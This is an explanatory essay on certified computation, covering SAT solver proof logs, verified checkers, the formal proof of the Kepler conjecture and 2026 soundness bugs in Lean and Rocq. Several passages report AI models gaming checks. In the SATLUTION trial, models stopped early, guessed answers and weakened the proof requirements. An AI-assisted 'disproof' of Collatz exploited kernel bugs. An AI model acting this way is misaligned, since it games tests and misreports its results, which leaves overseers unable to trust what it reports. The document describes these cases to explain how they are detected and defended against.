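Heule and colleagues divided the problem into a million cases, each with some of the numbers already placed, and had a solver write a log for each case. Another log proved that the cases covered every possibility. They checked all the logs, but 200 terabytes was too much to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte file that describes how to divide the problem into cases. Anyone can use it to rerun the solver, which takes about 13,000 processor hours, and check the new logs, which takes another 16,000. The second run doesn't require trusting the solver either, because the checker tests every line the solver writes.

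The program used for the original check had not been formally verified. Later in 2016, Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp repeated the check with a program they had proved sound in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that the solver took 508 processor days to generate new logs totalling 175 terabytes. Adding hints took another 871 processor days and increased the logs to 389 terabytes. The verified checker then ran for 2,608 processor days, about five times as long as the solver, but never used more than 67 megabytes of memory.

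That checker could not handle RAT steps. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues extended it to LRAT and built another verified checker in the proof assistant ACL2. Their Coq theorem states that for every formula and every sequence of hints, if the checker returns "true", the formula is unsatisfiable. Since the theorem covers all sequences of hints, the program that writes the hints does not have to be correct.

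Even when a checker's source code has been proved correct, its users still have to trust the compiler. The checker cake_lpr, by Yong Kiam Tan, Heule and Magnus Myreen, avoids this by using CakeML, a compiler that has itself been proved correct. The guarantee therefore extends to the machine code that the processor runs.

Errors in unverified checkers show why verifying a checker is worthwhile. Philipp found that lrat-check, a program distributed with drat-trim, accepts an empty clause without any hints. It therefore accepted (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x2) as unsatisfiable, although setting x2 to true satisfies it. Drat-trim reads numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it interprets −010 as −8. Given the clauses x8 and ¬x10, with the latter written as −010, it detects a contradiction that doesn't exist.

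### Competition rules and errors in solvers

The yearly SAT Competition, where developers compare their solvers, has done much to make proof logs routine. It required them in special tracks in 2013 and, according to Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues, throughout the main track from 2016. The organisers had also supported resolution proofs, which spell out every small inference, but dropped them because they took too much space and no recent participant had wanted to produce them, according to the competition's *Certified UNSAT* rules. Even some of the more compact DRAT logs exceeded 100 gigabytes in 2014.

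Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a single wrong answer or incorrect log now disqualifies a solver. Entrants choose among several verified checking tools, including cake_lpr. In 2025 the solver had 5,000 seconds per formula and the checking tools had 45,000. If checking ran out of time, the formula counted as unsolved, even if the solver's answer was right. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their logs quick to check.

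The rules let solvers that use techniques without certificates enter an Experimental track. Solvers in the Parallel track, which run on many processor cores, must supply an assignment for "satisfiable" but need not supply a log for "unsatisfiable". The 2026 winner of the Parallel track was a version of Mallob, a solver from the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes. The group reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that a variant that checked its proofs while running did significantly worse. That variant also used a different underlying solver, so checking may not explain the whole gap. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announced a formally verified version of this live checking that adds less than 20% to the running time of the unverified kind.

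Solvers do make the errors that logs guard against. In 2026, Philipp tested solvers against verified checkers and other independent tools, and found several that wrongly answered "unsatisfiable". One was z3, a widely used SMT solver, which handles formulas about things like numbers and sets as well as true-or-false variables. It gave that answer for a formula describing a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four members, although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution. Another solver, clasp, reported an optimum when a better solution existed, and its maintainers fixed the error within three days of Philipp's report.

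### Solvers that AI systems wrote

Developers can let an AI system rewrite a solver without reading every change, because a log makes the solver's origin irrelevant. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* with a system called SATLUTION, in which two AI models revised five solvers from the 2024 competition over 70 cycles. Each new version first ran on formulas with known answers. It had to provide a correct assignment for every "satisfiable" answer and a DRAT log that an outside checker accepted for every "unsatisfiable" one. Only versions that passed went on to the speed tests that guided the next revision.

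The best version solved 347 of the 2025 competition's formulas, while that year's winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 on the same machines. Yu and colleagues call the winner human-designed, but *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* describes how its developers improved it with help from three language models.

The checks caught four SATLUTION versions that gave wrong results or invalid proofs, and another eleven that crashed on some formulas. In an early trial without the initial written rules, the models tried stopping early and predicting that a formula was satisfiable, and made edits that weakened the proof requirements. Both could have scored well on speed tests alone. By 2026 the SAT Competition had separate prizes for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which had to follow the same certificate rules as all other entries.

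*LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an SMT solver whose code was written entirely by AI. It solved nearly as many problems as established solvers, though only for one type of formula. The hardest part was getting it to produce proofs that Lean would accept, which took considerable human guidance. The solver still fails to produce a valid proof for some problems. Its answers to those problems can't be certified, but the failure doesn't cause anyone to accept a false answer.

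Philipp had AI agents write the checkers too. For LRAT, the agents wrote a specification, a checker and a soundness proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, then a faster checker in the programming language Rust with its own machine-checked proof. A human reviewed the specifications but not the code or the proofs. The Rust checker was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr on 29 logs, though it relies on an ordinary compiler being correct. The agents also tested the proof by damaging the code. In one test they swapped the commands that report the verdict, and the altered checker still passed verification even though it printed "verified" for every log it rejected. They then extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict, but the few lines that print it must still be trusted.

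### When the formula is wrong

A valid log shows only that the formula has no solution, and the formula may misrepresent the problem. Philipp found an example in Sundance, a new SMT solver for checking programs. Its input can contain temporary assumptions, but Sundance kept them all after they expired. When the only contradiction involved an expired assumption, Sundance returned "unsatisfiable" and wrote a proof. A verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid for the wrong set of assumptions that Sundance had used.

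A 19-line program wrote the formula for the Pythagorean problem, and Heule and colleagues considered the program short enough for people to check by reading. Some mistakes in it would be harmless. If the program had missed a few triples, the formula would be easier to satisfy, so the impossibility for 7,825 would still hold. But if it had included three numbers that are not a Pythagorean triple, the contradiction might depend on them. For an "unsatisfiable" answer, the translation must never exclude a genuine solution. Anyone can check the split for 7,824 directly against the triples, without using the formula.

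Other translations are too complicated to confirm by reading. Heule and Manfred Scheucher used a SAT solver to show that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Because there are infinitely many ways to place 30 points, the formula uses the orientation of each group of three points instead of coordinates. The orientation is whether going through the three points in order means turning left or right. The formula also relies on assumptions about how the points are arranged, which are supposed to lose no generality.

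*Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024) reports a proof in Lean that the translation is correct. If 30 points without an empty hexagon existed, the formula would have a solution. It has none, so no such points exist. The work took about 300 hours over three months and produced some 4,700 lines of Lean, of which 1,550 justify the translation and the simplifying assumptions. Much of the rest develops the geometry these arguments need. A single set of 29 points without an empty hexagon, which a program can check directly, is enough to show that 30 is the smallest number that guarantees one.

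This leaves a gap between the Lean theorem and the log that a separate checker accepted. The project named better connections between proof assistants and verified SAT tools as a key challenge. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) addresses the gap by turning the logs into Lean theorems.

### When every log must be enormous

Some formulas have no short log of the basic kind, however good the solver is. The standard example encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes with no two sharing. For each pigeon, one clause lists the holes it might be in. For each hole and each pair of pigeons, another clause prevents both pigeons from being in that hole. The formula is obviously unsatisfiable and has only about n³ clauses.

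In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of this fact is exponentially long in n. Resolution has a single rule, which derives A ∨ B from x ∨ A and ¬x ∨ B. Every RUP line can be expanded into a modest number of resolution steps, so logs made only of RUP lines must be exponentially long too. Any solver that relies only on such steps also takes exponential time, because it has to produce the clauses one by one.

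Haken's theorem doesn't apply once a log can introduce abbreviations. In 1976 the computer scientist Stephen Cook had already used them to give a proof whose length is bounded by a fixed power of n. His proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the removed pigeon's hole. This would leave n pigeons in n − 1 holes, still without sharing. A new variable for each pair of remaining pigeon and hole describes the new arrangement, and repeating the step eventually puts two pigeons in one hole. RAT steps can introduce these variables, and Heule and colleagues note that DRAT is as powerful as resolution with abbreviations, up to a polynomial difference in length. A solver still has to find useful abbreviations, which is far harder than checking them.

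People solve the pigeon problem by counting, which clauses express badly. VeriPB is a log format and checker for *pseudo-Boolean* constraints, which are inequalities with whole-number coefficients and variables that equal 0 or 1. For three pigeons and one hole, the variables x, y and z each equal 1 if the corresponding pigeon is in the hole and 0 if it isn't. The clauses that forbid any two pigeons from sharing the hole become x + y ≤ 1, x + z ≤ 1 and y + z ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≤ 3, and dividing by 2 and rounding down gives x + y + z ≤ 1. The same method shows that each hole contains at most one pigeon, however many pigeons there are. Adding these limits for all n holes gives a total of at most n, which contradicts the total of at least n + 1 obtained by adding the constraints that each pigeon is in a hole.

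Logs of this kind can also justify choices based on symmetry, like the one for 2,520. *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) describes how, and notes that how a solver found the symmetry is mostly irrelevant to the proof. The logs can also certify that a solution is optimal, by giving the solution and then deriving a contradiction from the assumption that a better one exists.

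More powerful proof rules need a more complicated checker. In the documentation for the 2026 SAT Competition, Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026) pair VeriPB with a formally verified checker, CakePB. VeriPB translates the log into a simpler format, and CakePB does the final check. The rules of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) require the same two programs.

Better rules can't make every log short unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. This doesn't limit how short the log for a single formula, such as the one for 7,825, could be. Heule and colleagues asked whether their theorem has a proof that people could read, or whether a huge division into cases is the best possible proof.

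## The Kepler conjecture: from referees to a proof kernel

Many computer-assisted proofs are less tidy than the Pythagorean proof, which is a short argument attached to an enormous log in a standard format. In the proof of the Kepler conjecture, 300 pages of mathematics and three computer programs depend on one another. At first, only human referees checked the proof.

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, where the balls fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998, and the *Annals of Mathematics* sent it to twelve referees. Adams writes in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that after five years the referees had found no error but would only say they were "99% certain". Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, wrote that they had not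 certified the proof and never would, because "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem" (quoted in Arthan's 2014 mailing-list post, *formal proofs*).

The calculations had exhausted the referees. The programs ran to about 40,000 lines and their results came without certificates, so accepting the results meant trusting the programs. For one of the three calculations, Hales and Ferguson had each written their own code and compared the two versions. This made an error less likely, but the referees still had no proof that each result was right. Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the panel, compared the situation to experimental science, where referees can't certify an experiment and can only look for inconsistencies in the paper. The proof appeared in full in 2006 without complete certification.

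### What Flyspeck checked

By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to bypass the referees with a formal proof of the whole theorem, including the calculations. He announced it in January 2003. The name comes from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The team announced the project's completion on 10 August 2014.

The proof assumes that a denser packing exists and derives a contradiction. It first divides space into cells, which reduces the problem to one ball and the balls close to it. The arrangement of these neighbours gives a planar graph, and a program lists every graph that a counterexample could produce, which Hales called "tame" graphs. For each one, linear programs (systems of inequalities without products or powers of the variables) show that no arrangement of balls fits it. The proof also needs nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities in up to six variables, such as the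 six edge lengths of a tetrahedron.

Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give these checking times:

| Part | Proof assistant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| 43,078 linear programs | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| List of 18,762 tame graphs | Isabelle | a few hours |
| More than 23,000 nonlinear inequalities, after subdivision | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor-hours |

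The project took about 20 work-years and produced roughly half a million lines of proof scripts, the commands that tell a proof assistant how to build a proof. Hales divided the main text into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for a formal proof of each. AI has since made this kind of work much faster. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 took 11 days and produced 13 million lines.

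Flyspeck checked a proof that Hales had rewritten, so it did not establish that the 1998 version was correct. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, explains that a new way of dividing space, which Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, made the text much shorter but the calculations longer. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant error in the hardest part of the original text. They also found a bug in the program that listed the graphs. It had not affected the 1998 results, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs. The referees therefore had good reason to withhold the last one per cent of certainty, even though the theorem was true.

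This time a referee could repeat the check. Hales reports that at least three parties ran every part of the verification: the team, the computer scientist Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. But rerunning the check only helps if the proof assistant is trustworthy, and there are two main ways to make it so.

### Theorems that only the rules can create

HOL Light uses a design that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. Milner's first proof assistant, Stanford LCF ("Logic for Computable Functions"), stored every step of a proof, and the proofs soon filled the computer's memory. Paulson (2022) notes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the computer could address little more than one megabyte, which dozens of researchers shared. In the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept only the theorems. The computer scientist Mike Gordon compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard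 who rubs out earlier parts of a proof to make room for the rest.

Without the steps, the system needs another guarantee that each theorem has a proof. Milner used the type system of the programming language. Every value in such a language has a type, such as "number" or "text", and Milner added the type "theorem". It is an *abstract type*, which means that only a fixed set of functions can create values of that type. Those functions are the rules of logic, and the code that contains them is the kernel. A simple kernel might have these three, where A ⊢ T means that T follows from the assumption A:

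- *assume* takes a formula A and returns A ⊢ A.
- *discharge* takes a formula A and a theorem T, removes A from the assumptions if it is there, and returns A → T ("A implies T").
- *detach* takes the theorems A → T and A and returns T.

Three calls prove that A → (B → A):

1. *assume* A gives A ⊢ A.
2. *discharge* B gives A ⊢ B → A.
3. *discharge* A gives ⊢ A → (B → A), with no assumptions left.

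The kernel returns an error if a program calls *detach* on two theorems that don't fit together, and the compiler rejects any program that tries to create a theorem without calling the kernel. Users can therefore add search procedures of any complexity, since a mistake in one may stop it from finding a proof but can't produce a false theorem. This is why Hales could accept lemmas from anyone who wanted a bounty. The main text of Flyspeck expands into about 1.3 billion applications of the kernel's rules.

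HOL Light has ten such rules and three axioms. Wiedijk, in *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, puts its kernel at about 700 lines, compared with 5,000 for Isabelle and 14,000 for Coq. Wiedijk also estimates that production software has around two bugs per thousand lines. At that rate the kernel would contain one or two, although people have studied it far more closely than most software.

In 2006 John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, used it to prove a simplified version of its own kernel correct. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so Harrison added an axiom asserting that a very large infinite set exists. With that axiom, he could prove in HOL Light that the simplified kernel never accepts a proof of a false statement. But he had translated the kernel's code into logic by hand and left out features that existing proofs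 needed.

### Proofs stored as data

The other approach is to keep the whole proof so that a different program can check it. This goes back to Automath, a language for writing mathematics that the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began developing in 1967. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk later named the *de Bruijn criterion* after him. A proof assistant meets it by "satisfying the possibility of independent checking by a small program", according to their definition as quoted in *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (Färber, 2021). Someone who doubts the proof assistant can write their own checker and trust only that program and the logic.

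In Automath, and now in Lean and Rocq, the stored proof is a *proof term*. The idea is to treat a proof of A → T as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of T. The notation λp:A. t means "the function that takes a proof p of A and returns t". A proof term for A → (B → A) is then

λp:A. λq:B. p

Given a proof p of A and then a proof q of B, it returns p. The statement that a term proves is its type, so checking the proof means working out the type and comparing it with the claimed theorem. Three rules are enough here:

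- A variable has the type recorded for it.
- If t has type T once p:A is on record, then λp:A. t has type A → T.
- If f has type A → T and a has type A, then f a, which means f applied to a, has type T.

The checker works through the term as follows:

1. The term begins with λp:A, so record p:A and go on to λq:B. p.
2. This begins with λq:B, so record q:B and go on to p.
3. The record gives p the type A.
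4. By the second rule, λq:B. p has type B → A.
5. By the same rule, the whole term has type A → (B → A).
6. This is the claimed theorem, so accept.

If the term ended in q, its type would be A → (B → B). That is also a theorem, but not the claimed one, so the checker would reject the term.

The third rule is the one that combines proofs. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, use it to prove that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Written in the same notation, their proof term is

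λf:A→B. λg:B→C. λp:A. g (f p)

Since f takes a proof of A and p is one, f p has type B. g takes a proof of B, so g (f p) has type C. The checker would reject g p, because p is a proof only of A.

The same kind of term can express much more complicated mathematics, but the proofs get long. Färber notes that files exported from proof assistants can reach gigabytes. To shorten proofs, a proof assistant can leave routine calculations to the checker. The checker then needs a further rule that treats two statements as the same if computation turns them into the same expression. Under this rule, a proof of a statement about 4 is also a proof of that statement about 2 + 2, and the term needs no steps for the addition.

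Wiedijk counts LCF systems as meeting the de Bruijn criterion because the user has to trust only a small kernel. Paulson considers LCF an alternative to the criterion, since an LCF system produces nothing that a separate program could check. This distinction matters to a sceptic who wants to use a different checker, but programmers can remove it by modifying an LCF kernel to record each step as it runs. A separate objection is that stored proofs take up space, and Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that they are a needless burden.

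### Certificates from an untrusted solver

Inside the Flyspeck proof, the team also used certificates in the ordinary sense. A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of an expression such as x + y under given linear inequalities. For example, maximise x + y subject to

x + 2y ≤ 4, 3x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The answer is 14/5, at x = 8/5 and y = 6/5. Substituting these values confirms that they satisfy the inequalities and add up to 14/5, but not that every other permitted pair has a sum of at most 14/5. The certificate for that consists of two multipliers, 2/5 for the first inequality and 1/5 for the second. Multiplying and adding gives

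2/5·(x + 2y) + 1/5·(3x + y) ≤ 2/5·4 + 1/5·6.

The left-hand side simplifies to x + y and the right-hand side to 14/5, so no permitted values give a better result. The multipliers must not be negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

Finding the multipliers is itself a linear program, called the *dual*. By the duality theorem, whenever a linear program has a maximum, some set of multipliers proves that maximum exactly. Both halves of the answer therefore have short certificates, unlike in the 300 friends problem.

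Solvers normally use rounded numbers, but the checker can still derive a rigorous bound from them. Suppose the solver returned 0.41 and 0.2. The same addition gives 1.01x + 1.02y ≤ 2.84. Since x and y are not negative, x + y is no larger than the left-hand side, so x + y ≤ 2.84. This bound is slightly weaker than 14/5 but still rigorous.

In Flyspeck, the multipliers had to show that a system of inequalities had no solution at all. Hales and colleagues give this small example:

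x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, 5 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 10.

Their multipliers for the first two inequalities are 0.704 and 1, which give 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176. Since y is at least 0, dropping its term leaves 1.704x ≤ 8.2176. But x is at least 5, so 1.704x is at least 8.52, which is a contradiction.

GLPK, an ordinary solver, produced the multipliers, and another program adjusted them so that the variables cancelled exactly. As with the program that adds hints to a SAT solver's log, nobody had to trust either program, because HOL Light multiplied and added the inequalities itself using exact integers.

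The original conditions on the balls are not linear and contain irrational numbers. In the example, 1.42 replaced √2, 3.15 replaced π and 6 replaced √35. Each replacement loosened the inequality. Admitting extra solutions is harmless here, as it was with the formula for the Pythagorean problem, but too much loosening can leave the linear program with a solution. This happened for about half of the graphs, and the software had to divide the problem into cases, such as x ≤ a and x ≥ a, until no case had a solution.

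The proof of the nonlinear inequalities also used untrusted help. A fast search program chose where to split the range of the variables, and HOL Light proved the bound on each piece. For example, take the claim that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. On that range arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference is at least 1 − 1.11 = −0.11, which is too weak to prove the claim. Splitting the range at 1.5 gives strong enough bounds. On the left half, arctan x is below 0.99, so the difference is at least 0.01, and on the right half it is at least 1.5 − 1.11 = 0.39. Flyspeck used sharper estimates to reduce the number of splits. All the arithmetic went through the kernel's rules instead of the processor's floating-point operations, which is largely why this part took 5,000 processor-hours.

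The list of tame graphs had no comparable certificate. Confirming that it was complete required Isabelle to go through about two billion graphs, which would have taken far too long with the kernel's rules. The team instead proved in Isabelle that the search program misses no tame graph, then had Isabelle translate the program into ordinary code and run it. The trusted base for this part therefore includes the translation and the compiler.

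### Auditing the result

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture combines results from separate runs of two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The final HOL Light theorem is that the conjecture follows from two assumptions, the completeness of the list of tame graphs and the nonlinear inequalities. An LCF kernel accepts no theorem from outside, so standard HOL Light could not combine results from around 600 separate sessions. The team built a special version that accepted a theorem from another session if a digital fingerprint of its statement, definitions and axioms matched. The graph theorem, proved in Isabelle, was translated into HOL Light by hand, a step Hales calls "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". In 2018 Wiedijk and Harrison produced a more automated translation. Experiments by Alexey Solovyev, who had verified the inequalities, suggested that HOL Light could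 check the graph classification itself in about 3,000 hours.

Mark Adams argued that a project like Flyspeck needs an independent audit in which the auditor assumes malicious intent. Participants may want money or recognition, and a deadline may tempt a manager to exploit a known flaw. To show that the risk was real, Adams printed an extract from a Flyspeck script in which he had changed a square in a true trigonometric formula to a fourth power, making the formula false. HOL Light still accepted the proof. Adams challenged readers to work out how he had done it and hinted that the trick was visible in the extract.

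Some of HOL Light's weaknesses come from OCaml, the language it is written in. In the version that Adams examined, the rules of logic were correct, but OCaml let a script change the letters in the name of a logical constant. A script could rename "true" to "false", use the altered name to prove "false", and then change the name back, leaving no trace in the final state.

Adams carried out a partial audit, which covered only the main text and left the three bodies of calculation as assumptions. A modified HOL Light recorded the steps of the proof in about seven hours, producing 159 megabytes of compressed files. Adams then replayed them in about six hours in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant he had written for checking other systems' proofs. Replaying them in a basic version of HOL Light took just over 30 minutes. HOL Zero arrived at the same final theorem and listed no added axioms. The recorded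 steps leave out the scripts' code, so tricks like the renaming could not carry over. Adams acknowledged that the audit was not independent, because he had worked on Flyspeck.

### What an auditor has to read

In 1998 the computer scientist Randy Pollack divided the problem of believing a machine-checked proof into two questions: whether it is a correct formal proof, and whether the statement it proves means what people say it means. A program can answer the first question, but the second requires someone to read the statement as the proof assistant displays it.

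The display can mislead. HOL Light writes "for all" as ! and "there exists" as ?. Adams made it display this theorem:

?x. !y. y = x

This theorem states only that some x equals a variable, which is trivially true. Adams had named that variable "!y. y", so the theorem appears to state that some number x equals every number y, which is absurd. Isabelle, Coq and Mizar had similar problems.

Wiedijk proposed a test for such problems. A system is *Pollack-consistent* if it can correctly read back the formulas it has printed, according to the definition Ken Kubota quotes on a mailing list. HOL Light fails on this theorem because reading back the printed text gives the absurd statement. But a system can pass and still display formulas misleadingly. For example, a system would pass if it printed "true" as "false" and "false" as "true", then swapped them again when reading.

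An auditor who has a trustworthy display can ignore the half-million lines of scripts. They need to read the final statement, every definition it uses directly or indirectly, the list of axioms, and the settings that control how formulas appear. For the Kepler conjecture, the statement is short:

For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, at most πr³/√18 + c·r² points of V are closer than r to the origin.

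V is the set of centres of balls with radius 1, so any two of its points are at least 2 apart. N balls have a total volume of 4πN/3, and a spherical container of radius r has a volume of 4πr³/3. Ignoring balls that cross the boundary, the density is therefore N/r³, which the statement bounds by π/√18 + c/r. As the container grows, c/r approaches zero.

A small error in the formal statement could have made the proof worthless. If it had read "for every r ≥ 1 there is a number c", it would have been trivially true, because any container holds finitely many points and c could be chosen large enough for each r. Hales and colleagues deliberately kept the statement simple and left out volume, which would have required more definitions. They also proved familiar facts about the definitions it uses, such as that π/4 differs from a partial sum of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … by no more than the first term left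 out, which would be false if π were defined wrongly.

The statement being proved can be longer than the checker. Appel and colleagues built a system that receives a program together with a proof that it is safe to run. They kept the trusted code under 2,700 lines, of which 1,865 define what "safe" means, mainly by describing the processor's instructions. A person must read these definitions, and also the axioms, since one carelessly chosen axiom could make every statement provable. Definitions that appear only inside the proof don't need to be read, because the checker tests every step that uses them.

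An auditor must also ask how independent a second checker is. Adams warned that using two proof assistants helps less if they share critical code. In a discussion about auditing Lean proofs, Chow (2025) raised the example of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers. If both checkers use the same version of GMP, an error in it could affect both.

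## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: errors in the checker

A second checker is useful only if it rejects the false proofs that the first one accepts. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, both accepted the same false proof.

The supposed theorem concerned a rule for positive whole numbers, which is to halve an even number and to multiply an odd number by 3 and add 1. Applying the rule repeatedly from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Extensive testing had found no exception.

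On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI help. It had no visible gaps, because it never used "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing proof. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof on 28 July to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. A system that proves False can prove any statement, including the Collatz conjecture and its negation, so Kumar's file was not evidence for or against the conjecture. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

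### Two unrelated bugs

The bug in Lean's kernel concerned definitions of new types. An author defines an *inductive type* by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a whole number is either zero or the successor of another whole number. The definition is *nested* if the new type appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle this case, the kernel builds an auxiliary type to replace "list of trees".

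In "list of trees", "trees" is a parameter. To build the auxiliary type, the kernel copies the definition of a list and puts "trees" wherever the definition mentions its parameter. But some types have a *phantom parameter*, which their values never use. If "tagged number" takes a parameter X but each of its values is just a number, X does not appear in the copy. Because the kernel checked only the copy, an author could replace X with a term that broke the typing rules and use it to derive False.

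Ordinary Lean code could not trigger this bug, because Lean's front end, which translates what people write into terms for the kernel, checks the parameter. An attacker had to send the definition straight to the kernel using a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, but de Moura called this misguided because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. The front end is untrusted by design, so the kernel has to reject bad terms by itself.

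nanoda did check phantom parameters, but it had a different bug. A *projection* is a term that takes one component out of a structured value, such as the first number of a pair. It includes the name of a type, and nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's file was built so that the term in the unexamined position was one that nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, but Kumar's file passed an older version.

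Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs surfaced together because AI models had become good enough to find them.

A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel and had the same bug.

### Other bugs found in 2026

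Three days before Kumar published the disproof, Lean's developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required running a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a metaprogram could already get a bad proof accepted in more direct ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the Collatz bug did.

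*Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guidance in The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with comparator, ideally together with external checkers such as nanoda.

After the Collatz bug, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. This led to six fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three as soundness fixes, one as a possible soundness fix and two as having no known effect on soundness. Only one of the six bugs could get a false proof past comparator, and only if the user ran no external checker. De Moura reported that nanoda caught all six.

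Proof assistants other than Lean have also had soundness bugs. In 2026 bug hunters using Claude found seven proofs of False in Rocq. Paulson traces several of Rocq's soundness bugs to how its kernel handles pattern matching in recursive functions, and acknowledges that Isabelle, which he helped to create, has had soundness bugs too.

By mid-September Selsam had found three more ways to prove False in Lean, this time with OpenAI's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them. One involved the kernel's record of terms it had already found equal. If the kernel had confirmed that a equals b and that b equals c, the record also treated a and c as equal, although a direct comparison might have failed to show this. The result of a comparison could therefore depend on which comparisons the kernel had made before. A specially constructed input used this to create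 a function whose type disagreed with the rule for computing it.

Another bug broke the separation between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. The statement "some whole number is less than 2" has one proof that uses 0 and another that uses 1. If a term could extract the number from the proof, these equal proofs would give equal numbers, so 0 would equal 1. The kernel forbids such extraction, but when it could not determine whether it was dealing with a proof, it proceeded as if it were not and skipped the safeguard. nanoda accepted the resulting proof of False as well.

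The remaining bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when none remain. The 32-bit counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use this to prove False. nanoda was unaffected because it does not use Lean's runtime.

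The same release stopped Lean from building with versions of the GMP arithmetic library older than 6.3.0, because bugs in them could make Lean unsound in rare cases. Chow had named GMP in 2025 as a possible common weakness of two checkers.

### A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from a string

Lean can also accept a false theorem without any error in the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a case that the security company Trail of Bits found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The case involved a function that extracts part of a string. Under the function's logical definition, a one-byte piece starting at an extremely large position is empty, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

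Lean has an optional command, native_decide, that lets a proof use the result of running compiled code. Trail of Bits evaluated the same expression with and without compiled code, and used the results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. They then used this contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed the check marks that indicate an accepted proof.

The kernel worked correctly here. native_decide adds an axiom for the result of the compiled code, and the kernel checks only what follows from that axiom. Anyone who asked Lean to list the theorem's axioms would have seen it alongside Lean's three standard ones. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement between the two versions five days after the report.

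Someone had to look for each of these attacks. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. Breitner is well placed to hear of such cases, but he would not have heard of an exploit that nobody noticed. In a related case, SATLUTION's early trial, the AI models weakened the proof requirements without being asked.

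### Are stored proofs worth keeping?

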